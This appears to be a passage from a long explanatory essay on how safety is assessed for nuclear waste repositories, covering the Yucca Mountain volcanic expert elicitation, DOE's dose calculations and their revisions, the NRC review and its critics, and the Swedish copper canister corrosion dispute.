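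A complete list is also not enough if analysts exclude the wrong things. In 2000, DOE excluded damage to waste containers from earthquakes, because the containers would hardly corrode in 10,000 years and metal shields would protect them from falling rock. By 2008 it had put the item back, and earthquake damage had become one of the two main sources of the calculated dose. (Critics have also proposed ways in which canisters could fail that developers had dismissed.)

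### Asking ten experts about a volcano

The other main source was volcanism, which was nearly excluded. Yucca Mountain consists of hardened ash from huge eruptions that ended more than 9 million years ago. Smaller eruptions have continued nearby, and seven volcanic cones less than 1.6 million years old lie 8 to 47 kilometres from the planned repository. The danger is a new dike, a sheet of magma that pushes up through the rock and could cut through the tunnels. A new eruption at one of the existing cones would not damage the repository.

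Geologists have found no such dike in the rock that would hold the waste. By the rule of three, 9.5 million years without a dike means that the rate is probably below about 300 in a billion a year. This counts against the highest estimates. Coleman and Marsh (2007), in *Reduced Likelihood of Volcanic Disruption of a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain*, disputed claims of one dike every million years, a rate at which nine or ten should have cut through the rock by now. But the record is too short to show that the rate is below the cut-off of 10 in a billion a year, which would take 300 million years without a dike.

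DOE therefore used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probability distributions. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how DOE's contractors ran the study. The contractors asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and received more than 70 names. They looked for people with a strong research record, time to spare and a willingness to consider other views, and wanted a mix of specialities and employers. Ten of the 17 people they invited accepted. Four were too busy, and three cited possible conflicts of interest, including people from the University of Nevada and from the research centre that advised the NRC. Researchers from both places presented their work to the panel instead.

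The experts attended four workshops and went on two field trips to the volcanoes. They heard scientists argue for rival theories, and the organizers taught them how to express uncertainty and about common biases of judgement. A team then interviewed each expert alone for two days. Afterwards the experts saw which of their assumptions affected the result most, defended their views before the others, and revised their answers. Each signed a written account of the reasons for their answers. The organizers had estimated 25 days of work per person, but many spent much longer.

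Nobody asked the experts simply to guess the probability of a dike hitting the repository. They built it up from parts. The study divided the region into squares one kilometre across. For each square, an expert's model gave the yearly rate of new volcanic events and the chance that a dike from an event there would reach the repository. The overall rate is

λ = Σ *rᵢ* *pᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the rate of events in square *i* and *pᵢ* is the chance that one of them reaches the repository. If a square produces one event every billion years and half of its events would send a dike into the repository, it contributes 0.5 in a billion a year. Twenty such squares would reach the cut-off.

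The experts disagreed about what should determine the rates. Some drew zones on the map and assumed that events were equally likely anywhere within a zone, so the result depended heavily on whether the repository lay inside an active zone. Others spread the risk outwards from past volcanoes, which gave the repository some of the risk from nearby Crater Flat. The experts also had to decide how far back to look (from 1 to 10 million years), how many volcanoes might lie hidden under sediment, and how long a dike could be.

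Most experts used several models and gave each a weight, in a diagram called a logic tree. Suppose an expert's zone model gives 4 in a billion and the smoothing model gives 20 in a billion. With weights of 70% and 30%, the mean is 8.8 in a billion, below the cut-off, but changing the weights to 60% and 40% raises it to 10.4 in a billion, above the cut-off.

### Combining the answers

Coppersmith and Perman report a mean and a 90% range for each expert. The table gives the yearly chance, in billionths, that a dike cuts through the repository. The cut-off on this scale is 10.

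| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09 to 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7 to 18 |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 1.0 to 15 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3 to 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.7 to 35 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
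| All ten combined | 15 | 0.5 to 49 |

The highest mean was about 20 times the lowest. Duffield's was so low because he relied mainly on the most recent past and expected new volcanoes to stay in Crater Flat. Even so, differences between the experts accounted for only about a third of the total uncertainty. The rest came from each expert's own doubts, especially about how to estimate a rate from so few volcanoes.

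The organizers averaged the ten distributions, giving every expert the same weight. They argued that they had designed the procedure to justify equal weights, since every expert had seen the same data, faced the same challenges and agreed to evaluate all the views. The experts also agreed to equal weights.

In a simple average, high answers count for much more than low ones. Thompson and Hackett together supply 43% of the combined mean of 14.6. Without them, the mean would fall to 10.3, barely above the cut-off. If Duffield had said zero, it would have fallen only to 14.4. One expert with a mean above 100 would have kept volcanism in the assessment even if the other nine had said zero, but no single expert could have had it excluded.

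The imbalance is right if each of the ten views has a 1 in 10 chance of being correct. The overall probability is then the average of the ten, for the same reason that a mean dose is the right measure of risk. But weighting the views equally is a judgement about who is likely to be right. A panel of ten can easily give a rare opinion ten times the influence it deserves, or leave it out.

Four of the ten experts had means below the cut-off. The median of the ten means is 12.5, and their geometric mean, which gives less influence to high values, is 10.7. All three ways of combining them give results narrowly above the cut-off, so volcanism is not excluded. Modelling choices mattered as much. When the organizers treated each volcano as a point instead of, more realistically, a long dike, the combined mean fell to 5.7, which would have excluded volcanism.

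The organizers tested whether another panel would have reached a similar result by drawing ten experts at random from their own ten, allowing repeats, a thousand times. They concluded that repeating the study would not change the answer significantly. This is true of the size of the estimate but less clearly of the decision, because applying the same procedure to the ten means in the table gives an average below the cut-off about 7% of the time. The procedure also assumes that the ten represent everyone who might have been asked, including those who declined.

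### More data and a wider range

*Characterize Framework for Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2004) recalculates the probability for a new repository layout, which probably explains why later accounts put the 1996 mean at 17 in a billion. An aerial magnetic survey in 1999 had also suggested that more volcanoes were buried near the mountain than the panel had assumed, so DOE convened another panel in 2004 and drilled into some of the buried rock.

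The drilling was mostly reassuring. Most of the buried lava was more than 5 million years old, and the youngest group, 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain, was about 3.9 million years old. Yet the experts' uncertainty grew. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), their new 90% range ran from about 0.6 to 100 in a billion, with an upper end roughly twice as high as in 1996. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly, partly because the experts considered a wider variety of models. This suggests that the first panel was somewhat overconfident.

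Decades of work had not changed the estimate much. In 1982, scientists at Los Alamos put the rate between 0.3 and 47 in a billion, almost the same as the panel's range in 1996. William Hinze, a geophysicist who advised the NRC, told the Las Vegas Sun that most scientifically acceptable estimates lay between 10 and 100 in a billion (*Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca*, 2005).

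Rechard notes in *Changes in Dose Performance Measures as Modeling Progressed* that volcanism stayed "at the threshold of being eliminated" while becoming a major part of the calculated dose. In the dose calculation, Helton and colleagues let the rate range from 0 to 776 in a billion. A slightly lower mean could therefore have removed one of the largest risks in the assessment. The cut-off is a sensible way to save effort on trivial items, but analysts have good reason to keep an item near it that could do serious harm.

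### Testing experts on questions with known answers

An expert's range is useful only if the expert can judge their own uncertainty. Experts are well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated when they give a chance of rain, and they find out the next day whether it rained. Experts who rarely get such feedback often do worse. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven prominent engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

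The volcanoes near Yucca Mountain are a similar case. In 1990, scientists at Los Alamos suggested that part of the youngest cone, Lathrop Wells, was less than 20,000 years old. In reply, the US Geological Survey dated the cone's lava to between 119,000 and 141,000 years old in 1991. Better measurements in 1999 gave an age of about 77,000 years, give or take 6,000, which is outside both groups' ranges.

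Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a way to use such checks. Experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each one, they give a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the range, one above it, and nine within it on each side of the middle value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with two answers below the range, two above it, and eight within it on each side of the middle value scores about 0.6. An expert with five answers in each of the four positions scores about 0.0001.

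Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and experts with very low scores may get no weight. Because the scores differ so widely, one or two people can get most of the weight. At Yucca Mountain, the result would have been close to 33 in a billion if Thompson had scored far better than the rest, and close to 1.6 in a billion if Duffield had.

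Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They set the performance weights using some of the test questions and checked the combined answers on the others. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration with narrowness of ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights gave better calibration on the held-back questions.

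This is good evidence that scores on some questions predict performance on similar ones, but not on questions whose answers nobody will ever learn, such as the yearly chance that a dike will fail. The test questions also ask for ranges with a 5% chance of error at each end, so 20 of them provide little evidence of how well an expert judges one-in-a-million events.

Building an estimate from parts helps here because experts' answers about some of the parts can be checked. The organizers could have asked the panel about the age of a buried lava flow before anyone drilled into it, or the length of dikes at old volcanoes elsewhere. Accurate answers would have supported the experts' figures for those parts, but given less support to the central assumption that volcanoes will keep appearing in the same places and at the same rate as in the past.

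### Drilling at a rate fixed by rule

At WIPP, the salt repository in New Mexico, the most important possible future event is somebody drilling through the waste without knowing it is there. People drill for oil and gas in the surrounding region, but no panel of geologists can estimate how likely a future driller is to hit the waste. American regulators took this risk seriously early on. In 1971, less than a year after the government tentatively chose a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for radioactive waste, investigators discovered many old drill holes there.

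How often people will drill over the next 10,000 years depends on what they value, what technology they have and whether they remember the site. The drilling record covers little more than a century, and there is no reason to expect the causes of drilling to last as those of volcanic activity in a region do. EPA therefore set the assumptions about drilling by rule. Its 1985 standard came with guidance of 3 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years for rock such as volcanic tuff and about ten times as many for sedimentary rock, which is more likely to contain something worth extracting. Under the later criteria for WIPP, DOE assumes that deep drilling will continue at the surrounding basin's rate over the previous 100 years, at random times and places.

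At a rate of 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, an average of three would hit a waste area of a tenth of a square kilometre, and the chance that none would is only 5%. Since drilling into the waste is close to certain, the calculation concentrates on how much waste each borehole would release.

The convention stops both DOE and WIPP's opponents from resting their case on a guess about the future, such as that people will be careful or that drilling will boom. Everyone can also check the record on which the rate is based. But the resulting probability of a release is conditional on the convention and is not a forecast. The convention can also distort comparisons between sites. Rechard and colleagues note that the lower rate for tuff and crystalline rock may make those sites look better than salt, even though nobody knows what future people will drill for.

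For Yucca Mountain, regulators went further and did not assign drilling a probability. DOE has to assume that one borehole penetrates a waste container at the earliest time when the metal would be decayed enough for drillers to go through it without noticing, and then calculate the dose.

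## Combining the scenarios into one estimate at Yucca Mountain

Once analysts have decided which failures to include and estimated how probable each event is, they must calculate the doses and combine them into one number that a regulator can compare with the limit. DOE did this for Yucca Mountain in the assessment supporting its 2008 licence application.

### Seven calculations

No computer can work through every possible future of a repository, so analysts group futures that share a type of event into scenario classes. DOE used four. In the nominal class, nothing disturbs the repository and the metal slowly corrodes. In the early failure class, at least one waste container or drip shield (a titanium cover that protects the containers from dripping water) is defective from the start. The igneous class covers magma, and the seismic class covers earthquakes.

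DOE split each of the last three classes in two, making seven calculations in all. The defect can be in a container or in a drip shield. Magma can flood the tunnels, or it can also carry waste to the surface and throw it into the air with the ash. An earthquake can shake the containers or shift a fault beneath them.

Analysts add the doses from the separate calculations to get the total. This assumes that two events together do as much harm as they would separately. The sum is too high if both events would destroy the same containers, since an earthquake can do no further damage to a container that magma has already destroyed. It is too low if one event makes another worse. Corrosion makes earthquake damage worse because a thin container breaks more easily, so DOE calculated corrosion and shaking together for the million-year period.

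### From rainfall to dose

For any given future, a chain of models calculates the dose in each year. The first models cover rain and snow soaking into the mountain. Some of the water drips into the tunnels, where it eventually gets past the drip shields and containers and dissolves some of the waste. Other models track the contaminated water as it sinks to the water table and then travels about 18 kilometres through the ground to the resident's well. The last model converts the contamination into a dose from drinking, eating and breathing. Only the eruption calculation works differently, because the wind carries the waste.

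Every link simplifies something. For example, the model sorts the containers into 20 groups instead of following each one separately. The groups depend on the type of waste, how much water flows through the rock above, and whether any of that water drips onto the containers. Some links are conventions. The resident drinks two litres a day from wells that supply 3,000 acre-feet a year (about 3.7 million cubic metres), a volume set by the regulations. If all the contamination ends up in that water, doubling the volume would halve the dose.

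### Two averages

The models need values for all 392 uncertain quantities. One is the distance between the cracks that carry water through the volcanic rock, which could be anything from about 2 to 80 metres. Analysts first choose one value for each quantity and average the dose over chance events. This inner average is

D̄(*t* | *e*) = ∫ *D*(*t* | *a*, *e*) *p*(*a* | *e*) d*a*.

Here *e* is the chosen set of values, *a* is one possible future, *D* is the dose in year *t* if that future happens, and *p* is the probability density of that future. The analysts multiply the dose in each future by its probability and add up the results. For earthquake shaking in the first 10,000 years, they calculated the dose for six possible dates and five amounts of damage, which gave 30 curves to average.

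They then repeated the whole procedure for 300 different sets of values and took the ordinary mean:

D̄(*t*) = (1/300) Σ D̄(*t* | *eᵢ*).

The rule compares this outer average with the limit. The analysts chose the 300 sets by Latin hypercube sampling, which Helton and colleagues describe. This method divides each quantity's range into 300 equally probable slices, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles the values into sets. The analysts used it because 300 purely random draws would have a 5% chance of missing the top hundredth of a quantity's range.

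The method covers each quantity well but misses some combinations. If a very high dose requires three independent quantities to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once, only about one set in a thousand will meet that condition, so there is roughly a three in four chance that none of the 300 sets will. DOE drew three separate samples of 300 to check that the mean was stable.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two averages fit together. Suppose only two scenarios can release waste: corrosion, which happens in every future, and a dike hitting the repository, which may happen. If a dike has hit by a given year, it adds 2 mSv to that year's dose. The example uses four sets of values instead of the 300.

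| Set of values | Dose from corrosion (mSv) | Chance that a dike has hit | Expected dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| C | 0.030 | 1% | 0.050 |
| D | 0.001 | 2% | 0.041 |

For set D, the inner average is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 2.001, which is 0.041 mSv. The outer average is the mean of the last column, 0.027 mSv. This is well below the limit of 1 mSv, so the repository passes. But no resident in this example receives 0.027 mSv. If set D is correct, people have a 98% chance of receiving 0.001 mSv and a 2% chance of receiving 2.001 mSv, about twice the limit.

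Averaging over everything at once would also give 0.027 mSv. Keeping the averages separate isolates the epistemic uncertainty, which appears in the last column as a range from 0.003 to 0.050 mSv.

### The result

The highest expected dose in the 2008 assessment was 0.020 mSv a year, a fiftieth of the limit. Rechard gives a 90% range of 0.001 to 0.083 mSv, so even the top of the range was less than a tenth of the limit. Most of the dose came from magma flooding the tunnels and from earthquakes shaking containers that corrosion had weakened.

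The maximum dose came at the end of the million-year regulated period, when the dose was still rising, so the model's true peak would come later and be higher. In earlier assessments, the dose mostly peaked within the period, but as engineers improved the containers, the releases moved later. Some of the waste remains radioactive after the period ends. Neptunium-237, which dominated the late dose in several earlier assessments, has a half-life of about 2.1 million years. A better container can therefore help a repository pass partly by delaying harm until after the period ends.

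The mean dose also doesn't show how high individual runs go. If one run gives 0.1 mSv only around year 300,000 and another gives 0.1 mSv only around year 900,000, their mean never exceeds 0.05 mSv. In the 2008 assessment, the peaks of the 300 runs averaged 0.038 mSv, nearly twice the regulated figure.

### How the estimate changed

DOE's estimate of the peak dose had moved a long way in 13 years.

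| Assessment | Peak dose (mSv a year) | Years after closure | Scenarios included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.9 | 290,000 | Undisturbed repository |
| 1998 | 0.4 | 750,000 | Undisturbed, with some early container failures |
| 2000 | 4.9 | 270,000 | Undisturbed, with earthquake damage to the fuel's metal tubes; magma in the tunnels; eruption |
| 2002 | 1.5 | 480,000 | As in 2000, with early container failures |
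| 2008 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | All seven calculations |

In the assessments of 1995, 2000 and 2002, the repository would have failed the 1 mSv limit that EPA adopted in 2008. DOE still recommended the site in 2002, based on the 2000 assessment. The limit in force at the time covered only the first 10,000 years, and the calculated dose stayed at or below 0.0015 mSv for the first 40,000 years.

NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, put the peak dose estimated in 2000 at about 6 mSv by the mean and 2 mSv by the median. It accused EPA of proposing in 2005 a limit of 3.5 mSv on the median to keep the site licensable, since the mean would have exceeded that limit. The estimate was still changing in 2008. The Department of Energy's *Total System Performance Assessment*, a public summary last revised that March, put the mean peak below 0.01 mSv, and the licence application in June gave twice that.

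The estimated dose fell from 4.9 to 0.02 mSv partly because DOE changed what it was calculating. The early assessments focused on the total release over 10,000 years, as Rechard notes in *Results from past performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, because the standard at the time limited releases. The 1995 dose was for someone 5 kilometres away, the 1998 and 2000 doses for someone 20 kilometres away, and the 2008 dose for someone 18 kilometres away. The 1995 figure also came from a single run that used an average value for every quantity, and the result of such a run generally differs from the mean of many runs.

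Design changes account for another part. Yucca Mountain's tunnels would lie above the water table, where air reaches the waste and spent fuel breaks down quickly once it is wet. From 1993 DOE assumed rapid breakdown, so it needed a container that would keep water off the fuel for a very long time. Engineers chose Alloy 22, a highly corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, for the outer layer and added the drip shields. Later they put the fuel in an inner canister, which made the containers less vulnerable to earthquakes.

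DOE also learned more about the site. The earliest models relied on boreholes drilled from the surface, while later ones used experiments inside the mountain and a three-dimensional model of water moving through the cracks and the solid rock. New data sometimes raised the calculated dose rather than lowering it. In 2002 the calculated dose from an eruption rose about tenfold, partly because analysts had doubled the chance that magma entering the tunnels would also erupt, and had raised the dose from breathing contaminated ash by a factor of 2.5.

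Much of the jump in 2000 came from the many models and values that DOE chose because they were likely to make the dose too high. Over the next two years, DOE replaced some of them with more realistic ones. It assumed a lower corrosion rate for the containers and used a range of values, instead of an upper bound, for how much neptunium dissolves in water. The peak dose fell from 4.9 to 1.5 mSv.

These causes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the 250-fold fall. If the whole fall had come from correcting mistakes, the final figure would deserve little trust, because a 50-fold mistake in the other direction would bring it up to the limit. But the 2008 figure partly describes a different repository, made safer by better containers. Some of the fall also came from removing pessimism that analysts had added on purpose, which does not mean that they had misunderstood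 the site.

The changes in data and models are a better reason for doubt. The range of 0.001 to 0.083 mSv reflects uncertainty about the 392 quantities, but not about the model's structure. It also leaves out some known disagreements. For example, experts had produced many different curves for how often strong earthquakes will strike, and DOE used only the mean curve. That probably overstates the danger, since the mean lies above about 80% of the curves.

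Corrosion is a more serious case. Alloy 22 corrodes so slowly that the experiments behind the 2000 assessment could barely measure the rate, and analysts had to project those measurements over hundreds of thousands of years. If the real rate is outside the range they chose, the 300 runs cannot show it. The revisions are therefore good evidence that the true uncertainty is wider than the published range, but they do not show by how much.

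### When pessimism misleads

Regulators call an assumption "conservative" if it is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. In 2000 DOE relied heavily on such assumptions, following the tradition of early reactor studies and the wording of the NRC's draft rules, which used the standard of "reasonable assurance". In 2001 the NRC changed the phrase to "reasonable expectation" and made clear that it wanted more realism.

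Even if each conservative assumption is modest, their effects multiply. Five assumptions that each triple the estimated dose raise it 243-fold, which is about the factor by which the estimate fell between 1995 and 2008. If the result is still below the limit, the repository passes with a margin of safety, but a result above the limit could mean either that the site is dangerous or that the analysts were too cautious.

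Conservative assumptions also make it harder to see which dangers matter. Alongside the 2008 assessment, DOE ran a more realistic version with less water dripping into the tunnels and slower corrosion. The peak dose fell only from 0.020 to 0.011 mSv, but earthquakes and corrosion no longer contributed noticeably, and the whole peak came from magma. Someone trying to make the repository safer might have paid for stronger containers because of the first result, though the second suggests they would have achieved little.

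The same problem affects comparisons between designs. The 2000 design was the first to have drip shields, yet its calculated peak was 12 times as high as the one calculated in 1998. The two totals alone would suggest that the new design was worse.

An assumption can be pessimistic about one period and optimistic about another. Assuming that containers fail early raises the calculated dose in the first 100,000 years, but it also means that water washes the waste away sooner, leaving less to reach people at 500,000 years. The limit applies to the highest dose in the whole period, so an analyst may have to model both early and late failure to learn which assumption is more cautious.

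Upper bounds are still the better choice when even an exaggerated danger is negligible. DOE assumed that if a drip shield is defective, the container beneath it corrodes over its whole surface as soon as water reaches it. This almost certainly overstates the corrosion, but defective drip shields contributed so little to the total dose that years of research into the real corrosion pattern would not have changed the decision. The NRC accepts such assumptions if the applicant justifies them and they overestimate the dose.

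A bound can also be the honest choice when nobody can make a realistic estimate. DOE assumed that any dike reaching the tunnels would destroy every container and drip shield in the repository, so it didn't have to predict how magma would flow through the tunnels. This assumption strengthens the claim that the repository meets the limit, but it makes 0.02 mSv a worse estimate of the actual dose. The loss of accuracy is greater here than with the drip shields, because magma is one of the two main sources of the dose.

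### The regulator's review

DOE applied for permission to build in June 2008, but later tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped paying for the review. By then Nevada and other parties had filed nearly 300 formal objections, known as contentions. The NRC suspended the hearings on them in September 2011. Two years later a federal court ordered the NRC to resume work with its remaining money.

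In NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014), the staff found "with reasonable expectation" that the repository would meet the requirements for the period after closure, including the dose limits, the rules on groundwater and drilling, and the requirement for more than one barrier. The finding is significant because the staff had questioned DOE at length and could have rejected its models. In announcing the report, NRC (2014) explained that before deciding whether to grant a licence, it would also need an addition to the environmental impact statement, hearings on the contentions, and a review by the commissioners.

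In January 2015 the NRC staff recommended that the commissioners not authorize construction, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*. The main obstacle was that DOE had not obtained all the land and water rights it needed, which had nothing to do with the dose calculation.

### The critics

Some of the most prominent scientific criticism came from Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist, and Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014. In *Science* in 2002, they objected to the choice of rock. Spent fuel is mostly uranium dioxide, which is stable for very long periods in deep rock without oxygen but not in the damp, airy rock of Yucca Mountain. The repository therefore depends heavily on its metal containers.

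DOE accepts the chemistry in its calculations. It assumes that the fuel breaks down quickly and relies on the other barriers to make up for it, which they do at the corrosion rates DOE uses. But the argument then depends on an alloy that has existed for only a few decades, whereas geologists can study how uranium dioxide has survived in natural deposits for millions of years. Ewing and Macfarlane's criticism is strongest as an argument about which kind of evidence to trust, and DOE does not answer that argument by calculating a low dose.

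Ewing had also questioned the method itself. In a published dialogue, *Performance Assessments of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (1999), he and the hydrologist Leonard Konikow called performance assessment, as then practised, essentially unscientific. They thought the models could be so uncertain that their results deserved confidence only over short periods. Martin Tierney and Rechard replied that an assessment is an engineering analysis that applies existing knowledge to a decision somebody has to make, and that its scientific content lies in the models it uses.

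A calculation that sets out its assumptions is easier to criticize than an expert's overall impression, but that helps only if critics get a chance to challenge the models and the analysts have to respond. At Yucca Mountain, the NRC staff challenged DOE's models and made its analysts respond, but the hearings in which opponents could have cross-examined DOE's experts stopped before reaching a verdict.

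Nevada filed most of the contentions. One of its main targets was the drip shields, which workers would install only shortly before the repository closed, perhaps a century after the first waste arrived. Nevada argued that DOE should not rely on equipment that a future government might decide not to buy. DOE answered that the shields were part of the design it was asking the NRC to license, so leaving them out would violate the licence. DOE would also need the NRC's approval to close the repository.

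This is a good legal answer, but it does not give the probability that the shields will be installed. The assessment allows for individual shields with defects, but it has no scenario in which Congress refuses to pay for any of them, because DOE excluded departures from the design. A simple calculation could test Nevada's objection by removing all the shields from the model and checking whether the repository still meets the limit. If it does not, the repository's safety depends on a political decision to be made in about a hundred years.

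### Where the project stands

Yucca Mountain has never received any waste. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t* (2026), it is still the only permanent repository site that American law designates for spent fuel, its licence application remains suspended, and DOE has spent nearly $15 billion on it.

The Trump administration now wants to store nuclear waste elsewhere. In July, Northey and Camacho (2026) reported in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* that it was seeking to store waste in states that volunteer. The next day, DOE advanced five states in the South and West as possible hosts for new nuclear fuel campuses, Camacho (2026) reported in *5 states advance in Energy Department’s high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program*. In August, Nevada's two senators announced a bill that would permanently rule out Yucca Mountain, Portuondo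 (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.

A repository in another state would need a new assessment. EPA wrote the Yucca Mountain dose limits for that site alone, so they would not apply elsewhere. The country has more than 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states, and the total grows by about 2,000 tons a year, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which gives background to a September congressional hearing.

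## Checking the argument when its conclusion cannot be tested

Nobody will ever compare the dose calculated for the year 500,000 with the real one, but engineers can check some of the many smaller claims the calculation depends on, such as how fast a metal corrodes or how much water flows through a crack. Sweden's plan to bury spent fuel in copper canisters has been checked unusually thoroughly, because some corrosion scientists argued that every canister would fail within a thousand years. The plan comes from SKB, the company Sweden's nuclear industry set up to dispose of its waste. SKB's regulator is the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM).

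### What each kind of check can show

Laboratory tests isolate a single process. To find out whether copper cracks under tension in a corrosive liquid, technicians slowly stretch a small bar in water containing sulphide, usually for one to four weeks. Two of five such studies found signs of small cracks. But the same cracks may never form underground, because sulphide reached the metal about 10,000 times faster in these tests than it would in a repository with intact clay (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019, *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*). A test without cracks would also prove little, because if a crack needs decades to start, the bar will break before it appears.

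Field experiments expose the metal to real groundwater, clay and rock, typically for a few years to several decades. King, Kolář and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, note that some have outlasted the early period when oxygen is still present and the clay is soaking up water. These experiments can test a model's predictions for the years they cover, but not its predictions for year 50,000.

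Only natural analogues, which are old natural or archaeological systems, cover the whole period. For example, sheets of natural copper have survived for more than 170 million years in mudstone on the coast of Devon in England. Researchers can use ancient copper to estimate corrosion rates and learn which conditions preserve the metal, but the copper and its surroundings are never quite the same as a canister's. Geologists also find only the copper that survived. If 990 of 1,000 ancient deposits had dissolved, the remaining ten would still look like excellent evidence of durability. Analogues are therefore evidence that copper can last, but they can't be used to estimate what share of 6,000 canisters will.

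Analogues still influence decisions. In the 1990s, a Canadian review group criticized a plan for titanium containers and had more confidence in copper, partly because ancient copper is available to study. In *Safety assessment of a KBS-3H spent nuclear fuel repository at Olkiluoto*, Neall, Pastina and colleagues (2008) assessed a variant of the Swedish design at a Finnish site and used analogues as supporting arguments outside the dose calculation.

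A regulator can also repeat the applicant's calculation. SSM's consultants did this with different software and some different input values, and calculated doses close to SKB's. This is good evidence against programming errors, but the consultants used similar conceptual models, so a process missing from SKB's model could easily be missing from theirs too. Strömberg and colleagues add that a recalculation adds little to a review unless the regulator also examines its data and assumptions.

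Finally, assessors can remove one barrier at a time from the model and see how much the dose rises. This shows how much safety depends on each barrier, but it can mislead when one barrier protects another. In the Swedish design, clay slows the corrosion of the canister. If a modeller removes the clay but leaves the canister's lifetime unchanged, the dose will hardly rise and the clay will look unnecessary.

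### How long 50 millimetres of copper lasts

In March 2011, SKB applied to build a repository about 500 metres down at Forsmark, on Sweden's east coast. It would hold about 6,000 canisters, each with a copper shell 50 mm thick around a cast-iron insert. Each canister would stand in a hole filled with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet.

Oxygen trapped in the repository at closure would corrode no more than about 1 mm of the copper. After that, the main known threat is sulphide, which is in the groundwater and which bacteria can also produce. How fast the copper corrodes depends mostly on how fast sulphide reaches it. A shell of thickness *d* that corrodes evenly at a rate *r* lasts *d*/*r* years. At 700 nanometres (nm) a year, a 50 mm shell (50 million nm) would last about 71,000 years.

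The table shows the result for the rates that *Exploratory what-if analysis of some debated canister failure modes* (Strömberg, Sonnerfelt and Öberg, 2019) gives for different conditions.

| Conditions | Rate (nm a year) | Time to corrode 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wet clay, with sulphide seeping through it | A few | Over 10 million years |
| The critics' proposed reaction with oxygen-free water | 10 to 100 | 500,000 to 5 million years |
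| Clay still partly dry, with sulphide arriving as gas | Up to 400 | 125,000 years |
| Eroded clay, with the highest estimated water flow and sulphide level | About 700 | 71,000 years |

The rate of 400 nm per year applies only until the clay is saturated with water, which takes up to several thousand years in the driest holes. At that rate, 6,000 years would remove 2.4 mm of copper.

The 700 nm rate cannot begin until the clay has eroded, which would require meltwater from a future ice sheet to reach the repository and dilute the salty groundwater. If the clay lasted 50,000 years, the shell would last until about year 121,000, past Sweden's main compliance period of 100,000 years. Few holes would have such a high rate. To fail within a million years, a shell must lose more than 50 nm a year on average. In another calculation for SSM, consultants assumed that the clay had eroded in every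 hole and that the groundwater everywhere was high in sulphide. Only a handful of the 6,000 canisters failed within a million years, partly because about 60% of the holes have no connection to a water-carrying crack.

All these lifetimes assume that the copper corrodes evenly. In experiments, pits have grown 5 to 25 times as deep as the average loss. If pits grew 25 times as fast as the 400 nm rate, they would go through the shell in 5,000 years. SSM's staff thought this unlikely, because the supply of sulphide gas falls as the clay gets wet and pits may grow more slowly as they age. But the calculation shows that a canister's lifetime can depend more on the form of corrosion than on the average rate.

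### The reaction the critics proposed

According to standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with water that contains no oxygen. In 2007, Peter Szakálos and colleagues, including Gunnar Hultquist of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported measuring hydrogen given off by copper in such water. They proposed that the water was corroding the metal:

Cu + H₂O → CuOH + ½H₂.

The reaction stops when the hydrogen around the copper reaches a certain pressure. The critics put this pressure at about a thousandth of a bar (atmospheric pressure is about one bar). Accepted data for known copper compounds give about a billionth of a bar. In a repository, the reaction can continue only as fast as hydrogen escapes through the clay, and at the critics' pressure, which is a million times higher, hydrogen would escape about a million times faster.

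*A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009), written by consultants for the regulator, SSM, recommended an independent experiment. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (2009) held a workshop on the dispute with experts chosen by SKB, the institute, SSM and the council. Many experiments followed. Scully and colleagues concluded that nobody had reproduced the high hydrogen pressures, that oxygen had leaked into some of the tests, and that many measurements were close to the instruments' detection limits. Nobody has isolated the copper hydroxide (CuOH) that the reaction is supposed to produce.

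Even if the reaction is real, it would not by itself destroy the canisters in time to matter. At 100 nm a year, the highest rate in the critics' experiments, it would remove 10 mm of copper in 100,000 years. Scully and Hicks used 1 mm in a million years as a pessimistic upper bound.

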